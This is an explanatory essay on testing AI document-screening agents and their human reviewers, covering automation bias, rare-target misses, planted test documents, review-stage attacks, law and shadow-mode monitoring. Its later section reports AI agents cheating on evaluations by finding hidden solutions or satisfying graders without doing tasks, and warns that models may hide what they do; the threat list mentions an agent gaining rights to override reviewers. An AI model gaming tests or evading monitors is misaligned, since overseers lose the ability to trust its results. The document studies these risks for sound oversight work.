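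People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. In both groups, participants were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. For a reviewer, that would mean dismissing a justified warning, and reviewers get used to dismissing warnings when nearly all of them turn out to be false.

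Both tendencies could cancel the benefit of an out-of-distribution (OOD) trigger. Suppose the reviewer's screen shows the agent's verdict, "harmless, 99%", beside each of the six extra evasions that the trigger caught in the monthly example. A reviewer who performed like the very experienced radiologists would stop only about three of them. A simple precaution is to hide the agent's verdict until reviewers have recorded their own, and to ask for a reason if they then change it.

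Replacing the human with another AI wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, a pilot study, found that AI agents' deference to false findings depended on where the findings supposedly came from.

### Missing what is rare

People tend to miss a target more often when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made it widely known in 2005 with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in their artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled when the share of images with a target was lowered from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

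Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates two possible explanations. People might become worse at telling targets from everything else, or they might demand more evidence before they report one. Researchers calculate a measure of each from the hit rate H (the share of targets reported) and the false alarm rate F (the share of non-targets reported):

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

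criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means that the person wants more evidence. These invented figures show how much the criterion alone can do:

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Violations missed | Harmless documents stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to frequent violations | 2.5 | 0 | 10.6% | 10.6% |
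| Used to rare violations | 2.5 | 0.75 | 30.9% | 2.3% |

The reviewer in the second row misses nearly three times as many violations despite being just as good at telling the two kinds of document apart.

Real searchers behave much like this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport security officers were affected about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average, but the direction of the shift was very consistent.

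Reviewers may also miss rare cases because their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, shorter sessions might help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious.

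All these people were searching images. Reading a contract is a different task, so the miss rates may differ. But violations in a review queue are rare. In the monthly example, about 1.5% of all referrals contained an evasion, and only about 0.3% of the extra referrals from the OOD trigger did.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Document reviewers seldom learn whether they were right to release a document, so their shift may be smaller than in many experiments.

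Reviewers could also become stricter. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time without feedback, they widen a category as its clear examples become rare. A reviewer who checks for misleading statements and rarely sees a blatant lie might begin to stop documents that would have passed a month earlier. An operator can't safely predict which way its reviewers will drift, so it has to measure the drift.

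The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven changes to the task that Wolfe and colleagues later tried. These included having two people search together, forcing slower answers, and adding common targets in the hope that people would notice more of the rare ones. The only change that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between longer stretches of rare targets without feedback. It also produced more false alarms, which matters in screening because a reviewer's false alarm may mean rejecting an innocent applicant.

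### Odd, but for what reason?

The participants in these experiments either had a specific suggestion to accept or reject, or knew what they were looking for. A reviewer who receives an OOD referral may have neither advantage. If a guard model flags an invoice as a probable forgery, the reviewer can check the supplier, the bank details and the order. If the invoice is referred only because its Mahalanobis distance is 130, when ordinary invoices are between 50 and 100, the reviewer knows that it is unusual but not what might be wrong with it.

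A document may be unfamiliar because of a new template or language, a poor scan, a strange payment term or an attempt at concealment. The reviewer has to think of the possible causes and rule them out, and there is no obvious point when the check is complete. Visual search researchers use the term "quitting threshold" for the point at which people give up. A reviewer will probably reach it quickly if the last hundred unfamiliar documents were all harmless.

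*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also cites evidence that automation bias grows as the machine's output becomes harder to verify. This is another reason to expect unreliable review of OOD referrals, because a reviewer who can't explain why a document looks odd may accept the agent's opinion that it is harmless.

To give the reviewer a better starting point, the operator could show the few reference documents closest to the new one, in addition to the highest-scoring passage, so that the reviewer can see how the new document differs. The operator could also list the violations that the rule covers, so that the reviewer can check for each one instead of searching without specific targets.

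It would help to ask separately why the document is unusual and whether it contains a violation. A reviewer who finds a harmless explanation for the oddity may not go on to check for a violation. For example, a résumé referred because it is in Swahili can still contain an invented degree.

Some documents will be as unfamiliar to the reviewer as they were to the agent. The operator needs to send these to someone with the right language or expertise, and reviewers need a way to answer "I can't tell" so that they don't have to guess.

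### Artificial threats at the airport

Airports have long had to check how well people find very rare things. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that an officer looks at an X-ray image of a bag and decides within seconds whether it might contain a prohibited item. If the officer decides that it might, staff search the bag again, typically by testing for traces of explosives and opening it. So few bags contain a bomb or a gun that airports can learn almost nothing from real finds about how many an officer misses.

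Threat image projection solves this by inserting a stored X-ray image of a threat into the image of a real passenger's bag while the officer is working. The software then reveals that the threat was artificial. Because the software inserts the artificial threats, it can calculate the share of them that each officer reports.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require threat image projection and that airports also use it to identify officers who detect too few threats. They say the system is meant to improve detection, which is not evidence that it does. They also point out that some images look unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible scenarios, and that this could make the system less effective. An officer who learns to recognise the flaws would score well on artificial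 threats without getting better at finding real ones.

The wider evidence that planted targets improve detection is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted targets, or catch trials, did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which each image gets two readings. Catch trials might still be better than a single reading with nothing planted. How planted targets are used probably matters too, since only bursts with feedback helped in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments. It seems safest to treat threat image projection as a way to measure performance that may also improve it.

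### Planting documents in the review queue

An operator can test human reviewers by placing synthetic evasion documents among the cases referred to them. The reviewers work under their normal conditions, and the operator knows the right answer for each synthetic document.

Planting synthetic documents also makes violations less rare in the review queue. Adding 100 to the queue of 2,983 would raise the share of documents with a violation from 1.5% to 4.7% and add about 3% to the reviewers' work. Telling reviewers the answer immediately after each planted document would give them feedback on violations without a stream of messages confirming that a document contained no violation.

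Results for individual reviewers would accumulate slowly. If ten reviewers each receive ten planted documents a month, a reviewer who catches all ten in one month could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%. After a year without a miss, over 120 documents, the upper bound would be about 2.5%. The operator can draw conclusions about the whole team, or about one family of evasions, much sooner than it can fairly judge one person. It should also count the harmless documents each reviewer stops.

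Several features of the airport system don't carry over. An artificial gun takes an officer a few seconds, while an artificial contract may take a reviewer half an hour. An X-ray image is also self-contained, whereas a good fraud reviewer will look up the supplier and discover that an invented one has no history. Unless the operator creates matching records in every system the reviewer might consult, the most careful reviewers will recognise the test most easily.

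Airports can also use stored images of real objects, whereas synthetic documents are often written by a language model. Reviewers could learn to recognise the model's style, just as officers could learn to recognise flaws in projected images. It would be better to use documents written by people with experience of the fraud, or real cases with the identifying details changed.

Acting on a planted document could also harm someone. If a tester adds a violation to a copy of a real person's résumé, a reviewer might reject the applicant or contact a former employer. The software should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer enters a decision and before anyone acts on that decision. It also has to keep planted documents out of the reference set and any statistics about real evasion.

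Planted documents can include only violations that someone has thought of, and reviewers may become good at finding those. The test is therefore least informative about unanticipated violations, which make OOD referrals hard. To look for these, the operator could have a second person independently review a random sample of released documents, although both reviewers may miss the same violation.

### Attacks on the review stage

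Someone who can't fool a reviewer may be able to interfere with the review. Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue that human oversight creates new targets for attackers. They drew a general map of the information that passes between users, the AI system, its overseers and their managers, and applied a standard list of six types of threat. In a screening queue, these would look roughly as follows:

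- **Spoofing:** someone obtains a reviewer's login and releases documents under that name.
- **Tampering:** someone manipulates the agent, or alters information on its way to the reviewer.
- **Repudiation:** a reviewer releases a document because of a bribe or a threat, and the logs don't show it.
- **Information disclosure:** an outsider reads the review system's data, which could include the reasons for past referrals.
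- **Denial of service:** the review software goes down, or the reviewers can't reach it.
- **Elevation of privilege:** the agent acquires enough rights to override the reviewers.

Flooding the queue with odd but harmless documents, as described earlier, is a denial-of-service attack on the reviewers' time. Anyone who can submit documents can attempt it. Limiting how much each sender can submit would help, as would an alarm for sudden growth in the queue.

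Ditz and colleagues recommend familiar protections, including encryption, monitoring for intrusions, red-teaming, and training staff to recognise manipulation and resist bribery or threats. They call their list a minimum, and they don't estimate how likely or damaging each attack would be. The main practical lesson for an operator is to include the review software and the reviewers in the red-team exercise, because a tester who examines only the agent could miss a much easier attack.

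### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and California require human involvement in some of these decisions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include software that filters job applications, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

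These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, but where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

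Because this protection covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organization could easily avoid it by having someone approve whatever the software recommends. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a screening agent whose reviewers almost never disagree with it, so automation bias could be a legal problem as well as a practical one.

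California has addressed reliance on software more directly with SB 947, which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced on 30 September that Gavin Newsom had signed several workplace laws, including SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027.

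National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that the law also covers employers who rely "primarily" on such a system. They must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The law doesn't define "primarily". Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and public prosecutors can also sue.

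SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, so it doesn't apply to a résumé screener. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring. SB 947 could apply to an audit agent whose findings lead to an employee's dismissal. An OOD score alone could hardly justify a dismissal under this law, because it contains no finding of misconduct to corroborate.

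Article 22 and SB 947 mainly protect people from wrongful decisions against them. An operator could comply with both and still let its agent clear every evasive document without human review. The mandatory trigger described earlier serves a different purpose, and most operators will have to adopt it voluntarily.

### Can human review make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms by reassuring the public without fixing anything. They can also shift the blame for an algorithm's mistakes from the agency that chose it to the employee who missed them.

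Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to present evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux agrees that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail, much as democracies place checks on officials. The four conditions that Ditz and colleagues adopt suggest a similar answer. If oversight fails because people lack time, information or authority, an operator can provide those things. Bias is weaker among experts doing realistic tasks, which gives some reason to think that this would help.

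Human review also arguably has purposes other than accuracy. An applicant whom a machine has wrongly flagged needs someone who can listen to an explanation and correct the mistake. This need is a good reason to keep a right of appeal even if reviewers catch few evasions, but it doesn't justify deploying a weak agent on the assumption that the reviewers will catch what it misses.

Green's objection is strongest where the operator has never measured its reviewers' accuracy. A company might accept an agent that misses 60% of evasive documents because "a human checks the difficult ones". If the reviewers catch only half the evasions that reach them, the human check does much less to justify using that agent. The operator could measure the reviewers' catch rate with planted documents before deployment, which would also supply some of the evidence Green wants institutions to produce.

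## How should the whole system be tested and kept under test?

A screening system catches a violation only if the agent or the trigger refers the document and a reviewer then recognises what is wrong with it:

overall detection = share of violations referred × share of referred violations that reviewers recognise

In the monthly example, the system with the trigger referred 46 of 100 evasive documents to reviewers. If the reviewers recognise 80% of those, they catch about 37. The other 63 get through, because the agent cleared 54 and the reviewers released 9.

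### Why separate tests can mislead

An operator can test the agent and the reviewers on separate sets of documents and multiply the two results only if the reviewers' test has the same mix of violations as the documents that actually reach them. In the hypothetical figures below, half the evasions are résumés with hidden text and half are résumés with invented jobs. The agent is good at finding only the hidden text.

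| | Evasions | Referred | Caught by reviewers who see only the printed page | Caught by reviewers who see the hidden text but can't check employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 50 | 42 | 27 (65%) | 40 (95%) |
| Invented jobs | 50 | 4 | 4 (95%) | 3 (65%) |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 31 | 43 |

Both groups of reviewers would score 80% on a test with equal numbers of each kind, so multiplying would give 37 in both cases. In general,

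overall detection = ā × r̄ + Cov(a, r)

Here a is the chance that the agent refers a document, r is the chance that reviewers recognise it if referred, and ā and r̄ are their averages. The covariance is positive when the agent tends to refer documents that reviewers recognise easily, and negative when it tends to refer ones they find hard to recognise, which is worse for the operator.

Reviewers' accuracy can also depend on how many documents the agent sends them. Without the trigger, the agent referred 40 evasions, and reviewers who recognized 80% of them would catch 32. With the trigger, it referred six more, but the queue nearly tripled. If the extra work and the smaller share of violations in the queue pushed recognition below about 70%, reviewers would catch fewer evasions than before, even though a test of the trigger alone would show an improvement.

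The operator can avoid both problems by submitting synthetic evasion documents through the ordinary intake and counting how many a reviewer stops. This takes more documents than planting them in the review queue, because many never reach a person, but planting them there tests only the reviewers. If reviewers stop 37 of 100 documents submitted through intake, the 95% interval for overall detection is about 28% to 47%. The operator can also record where each missed document got through to learn which stage to fix.

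### Limits set before the test

A team that has built an agent has a motive to find the agent's results acceptable, so the operator should write down what would count as failure before anyone sees the results.

Researchers who use language models to screen scientific papers have the same problem as other operators of screening agents: relevant papers are rare, and a paper that the model rejects may never be checked again. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, make ten recommendations for testing such models. They call the miss rate, the share of relevant papers that a model rejects, "lost evidence". Before deploying a model, users should set a limit on lost evidence, test the model on a random sample of the papers in question, and report the uncertainty. If the loss exceeds the limit, they should change the model or its instructions, or send the papers to people. If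 there is no clear way to improve the model, people must do the screening.

The limit should depend on how much harm a miss does. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed published decisions by nine models on 9,695 papers, of which 515 were relevant. The table shows the results for five of them. Its last two columns add false alarms and misses together, counting each false alarm as one review and each miss as 10 or 1,000 reviews.

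| Model | Relevant papers missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost, miss = 10 reviews | Cost, miss = 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 326 (63.3%) | 213 | 94.4% | 3,473 | 326,213 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 226 (43.9%) | 331 | 94.3% | 2,591 | 226,331 |
| GPT-4o | 30 (5.8%) | 1,743 | 81.7% | 2,043 | 31,743 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10 (1.9%) | 7,598 | 21.5% | 7,698 | 17,598 |
| Ministral 8B (kept everything) | 0 | 9,180 | 5.3% | 9,180 | 9,180 |

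The researchers' preferred measure is the correlation between a model's decisions and the right answers, with each relevant paper counted ten times. It selects GPT-4o, as does the simple cost at that weight. They admit that they have no independent reason for choosing ten. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews, the cheapest option is for people to read everything. An operator who left this weight open until after the test could justify almost any of the five. (All of these models are more than a year old, so the table says little about how well current ones screen papers.)

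An operator of the résumé screener might write down limits like these:

| Measurement | Limit | Action if exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Overall miss rate on 300 independent résumés with hidden text | 95% upper bound of 20%, which allows at most 48 misses | Keep the existing process, repair the system and test it on new documents |
| Referrals in a month of live documents | 1,500 | Delay deployment until the operator has updated the reference set or found more reviewers |
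| Longest wait for a review | 5 working days | Bring in reserve reviewers and stop adding new sources of documents |

In the first row, 48 misses is a measured rate of 16%. The measured rate must be below the limit to leave room for chance. Much stricter limits need much larger tests. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of safety methods for AI systems that use tools, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) write that many teams tolerate catastrophic events in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test scenarios. By the formula for a clean test, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent scenarios without a failure.

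Lowering the referral threshold reduces misses but lengthens the queue, so a threshold that meets the limit on one may exceed the limit on the other. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the system isn't ready to deploy, and the operator should resist relaxing whichever limit is less convenient.

The first row uses intervals based on the binomial distribution. Madeyski and colleagues advise against these because papers are unlikely to be independent of each other. This is a serious concern for synthetic documents that share templates, but much less so for a simple random sample of live documents, where the random draw justifies the calculation even if many documents are alike.

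They also recommend that when a model fails to classify a paper, tests count it as referred to a person instead of dropping it from the results. For a screening agent, that is fair only if the live system also refers such files to a person. The more expensive hireEZ detector often timed out on very long résumés. If a system cleared those files by default, an applicant could get past it by adding pages, and a test that left out those files would not reveal this.

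### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent reads live documents and records its decisions, but the operator acts only on the decisions of its existing process. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests shadow mode for high-risk uses in medicine, because it lets an organisation assess a model without putting patients at risk.

Qi and colleagues place shadow mode after tests on stored documents, simulations and red-teaming. They recommend it for measuring the real rate of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which a synthetic test can't supply because the tester decides how many unfamiliar documents to include. Suppose the operator set the threshold so that the system would refer 1% of familiar harmless documents, and in shadow mode it would have referred 2.94% of all harmless ones. If it refers 98% of documents of an unfamiliar type, the share u of that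 type satisfies

0.01 × (1 − u) + 0.98 × u = 0.0294, which gives u = 2%

The operator usually won't know the 98% in advance, but people can read a sample of the documents that would have been referred and sort them by what made them unusual. They might find that most are in one language or come from one supplier's new template. The operator can then check those documents, update the reference set and measure again before any applicant or supplier has had to wait. One month may not be enough, because a résumé screener might not receive graduate applications until spring, and an audit agent might not receive year-end adjustments until winter.

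Shadow mode reveals less about misses. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a year-long trial in which a model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while the existing system continued to distribute rental assistance. During the trial, 22 of them used homelessness services, close to the 20% the researchers expected. The researchers could check the predictions because people who became homeless appeared in the services' records whether or not the model had listed them. An audit agent has no equivalent record to check against, because a forged invoice it clears may never be discovered.

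A quiet period in shadow mode is therefore hard to interpret. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a small but unusually candid example, a detector that reads the output of an AI system and looks for errors disguised as plausible text. Before looking at the shadow results, Wu set three conditions for letting the detector affect quality scores and alert a person:

- no recurring false alarm remained unfixed
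- the detector had made at least one confirmed catch, or had raised no alarms at all
- days without an alarm cost almost nothing

In the trial run, the detector kept raising false alarms because it mistook repeated star ratings for meaningless filler. Wu fixed this the same day. The detector then raised no alarms for 26 days, met the conditions and went live, and it raised none in the next 12 recorded days. Precision can't be calculated without alarms, so the rules written beforehand didn't allow Wu to report it as 100%.

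The second condition would be too weak for a screening agent, since an agent that detects nothing would also meet it. In stored examples, Wu's detector caught all six errors of the kinds it was built for and none of four new kinds. During shadow mode, an operator should add synthetic evasion documents to the live stream and count each one the agent doesn't flag as a failure.

Wu's account also shows why the connections between the parts need checking. Just before using the switch meant to make the detector live, Wu discovered that it was not connected. On the first live day, the detector's verdicts arrived after the software had prepared the material for scoring, so they had no effect, although according to the report they did. In a screening system, the equivalent fault would be a trigger that correctly marks a document for referral while the document goes through anyway. Wu tests each rule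 by switching it off and confirming that the example it should catch now gets past. An operator could do the same with the OOD trigger on a copy of the system.

Qi and colleagues recommend following shadow mode with a canary release, in which the new system handles a small share of live work and the operator can quickly restore the old one. Reviewers then make real decisions, which they may take more seriously than practice ones. Evaders also start to get results they can learn from. They have no reason to adapt during shadow mode, because the agent's verdicts don't affect anyone.

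### Reading what the agent cleared

If reviewers read only the documents the agent refers to them, they will never see the violations it clears, and its record will look good however many it misses. Someone therefore has to read a random sample of the cleared documents.

A literature review on software testing shows how much such a sample can change the result. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, had Claude Opus 4.8 screen the titles and abstracts of 2,245 papers. The model kept 178 and excluded 2,067. The two researchers then read all 178, along with a random tenth of the exclusions, without seeing the model's decisions or each other's. That made 385 papers:

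| | People would keep | People would exclude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the model | 114 | 64 | 178 |
| Excluded by the model and checked | 1 | 206 | 207 |
| Excluded by the model and not checked | unknown | unknown | 1,860 |

The model kept 114 of the 115 papers that people wanted, a recall of 99.1%. The paper correctly describes this as recall on the checked set. But that set includes everything the model kept and only a tenth of what it excluded, so misses are heavily under-represented. The 207 checked exclusions included one miss. If the miss rate is the same among the 1,860 exclusions that nobody checked, they would contain about nine more, and recall over all 2,245 papers would be about 114 out of 124, or 92%.

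Even that figure is uncertain because it is based on a single missed paper. The researchers calculate that the unchecked exclusions could include from 0 to about 50 relevant papers, so recall could be between 69% and 99%. The missed paper was also a borderline case that the reviewers agreed to keep only after discussing its full text. If the same papers are hard for both people and the model, a human check will miss some of the model's mistakes.

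Relevant papers made up at least 5% of that collection. Violations among cleared documents are usually much rarer, and the sample has to be correspondingly larger. If 0.1% of cleared documents contain a violation, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is 1 − 0.999^n:

| Cleared documents read | Chance that at least one contains a violation | Average number of violations |
|---|---|---|
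| 200 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 693 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 2,995 | 95% | 3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

This assumes that readers recognise every violation in front of them. If they recognise 80%, they need to read 3,744 documents for a 95% chance of finding one. Estimating the violation rate takes more reading than finding a single violation. Someone who found 10 violations in 10,000 documents could say only that the true rate was probably between 0.05% and 0.18%.

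Reading 2,995 documents would take about as long as reviewing the whole month's queue in the earlier example. An operator could read 250 a month and combine the results over a year, but would be slow to notice a sudden change.

The operator can save time by reading more of the documents that are more likely to contain violations. Suppose half the misses are in the tenth of cleared documents with the highest scores. Prevalence there would be 0.5%, and reading 598 of those documents would give a 95% chance of including at least one violation. To estimate the overall rate, the operator must then weight each miss by the number of documents it represents. If the operator reads one in 20 of the high-scoring documents and one in 400 of the rest, a miss counts as 20 in the first group and 400 in the second. The operator should always read some of the lower-scoring documents, because they contain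 the misses the agent was most confident about.

### Using AI to find what people would miss

A second AI system can read far more documents than people can. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, used one to look for cheating in its own tests by reading transcripts of what AI agents did while attempting tasks. Some agents had found the solution somewhere they weren't supposed to, or had satisfied the grading software without doing the task. Staff had too many transcripts to read, and CAISI warns that spot checks may miss behaviour this infrequent.

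CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three language models read each transcript along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what did and didn't count. The list also had an "other" category for cheating nobody had anticipated. For each suspected case, a model gave its confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported detections whose confidence scores averaged at least 5. People then validated every instance of successful cheating that CAISI described. CyberScoop reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also combines manual review with monitoring by language models, and that it has warned that future models may be better at hiding what they do.

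Much of this would suit a screening system. The message numbers let a person check a claim quickly, and the "other" category lets the models report something new. But validating detections only removes false alarms and can't reveal cheating that all three models missed, so an operator who copies the method still needs people to read a random sample of what the models did not flag.

Averaging can also hide useful disagreement between models. If one model gives a document 10 and the other two give it 2, the average is 4.7, just below the cut-off. Disagreements between the two hireEZ detectors often pointed to real manipulation. When a miss would have serious consequences, it would be safer to refer a document if any one model gives it a high score, as long as reviewers can handle the extra work.

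### When to test again

A test result applies to the version of the system that was tested. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating each changed version as a new candidate that must pass testing from the beginning. The canary release should have a written stop condition and a named person or body with authority to stop it. The candidate must not change during the release, or the operator would be monitoring a version other than the one that passed.

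**A new model** needs the full test, even if the supplier describes the update as minor. If the OOD scores use the model's activations, the operator also has to recalculate them for the reference set and reset the threshold, because distances from different models aren't comparable. An operator who rents a model may not know when it changes. Running a small fixed set of documents every day would help detect changes, although a few decisions changed in Tuzhykov's repeated runs even when the system hadn't.

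A rule change can make the labels on test documents wrong. If an employer decides to allow hidden keywords in résumés, test résumés that contain them no longer break the rule. Someone has to relabel those résumés before the next test run, and reviewers need the new rule at the same time as the agent.

A drift in the documents should change the referral rate. If 5,000 documents arrive each week and the system normally refers 1% of them, chance alone would rarely take the weekly number of referrals outside the range from about 29 to 71. A higher number might mean that a new type of document is arriving, and a lower one might mean that text extraction has failed. Qi and colleagues suggest using drift detectors to prompt new stress tests. The operator should also retest on a fixed schedule, because a drift towards evasion that looks routine may not affect the referral rate at all.

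After a confirmed miss, the operator should search the documents the agent has already cleared for similar ones, because other people may have used the same template. The operator should also find out whether the agent, the trigger or a reviewer let the missed document through, and then test the repaired system on that whole family of evasions.

Qi and colleagues recommend catching regressions by replaying past incidents, red-team attacks and artificial edge cases after every change to the model or the software around it.

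### Where a confirmed miss should go

Confirmed misses are probably an operator's most valuable test documents, because real evaders wrote them and they got past screening. They are also the best material for improving the agent, so the developers will want to train on all of them.

If the operator gives the developers every case the agent missed, none will be left for a fair test of the retrained agent. But if the operator keeps them all for testing, the agent will go on making mistakes that the developers could have corrected.

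The operator should therefore divide the misses by family, as with synthetic documents. Suppose it confirms 40 misses in a year, from 10 templates. It could give the developers all the documents from six templates and keep those from the other four for a test the developers never see. If the retrained agent catches everything from the six but only half from the four, it has learned the templates better than the underlying trick.

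If the screening agent has missed only one document, there aren't enough misses to split between training and testing. That document can be used for training, and a tester who hasn't seen the fix can write new test documents that hide the same violation in other ways.

Wu doesn't let failures on the four new kinds of error block a release, because that would put pressure on people to reclassify the hard cases. A screening operator does need some held-out results to block deployment, so someone outside the development team should control which documents belong to that test. Once developers have examined a held-out document to find out why the agent missed it, the operator has to move it to the training material and replayed incidents and put a new document in the test. Qi and colleagues also recommend replacement for tests that developers use repeatedly.
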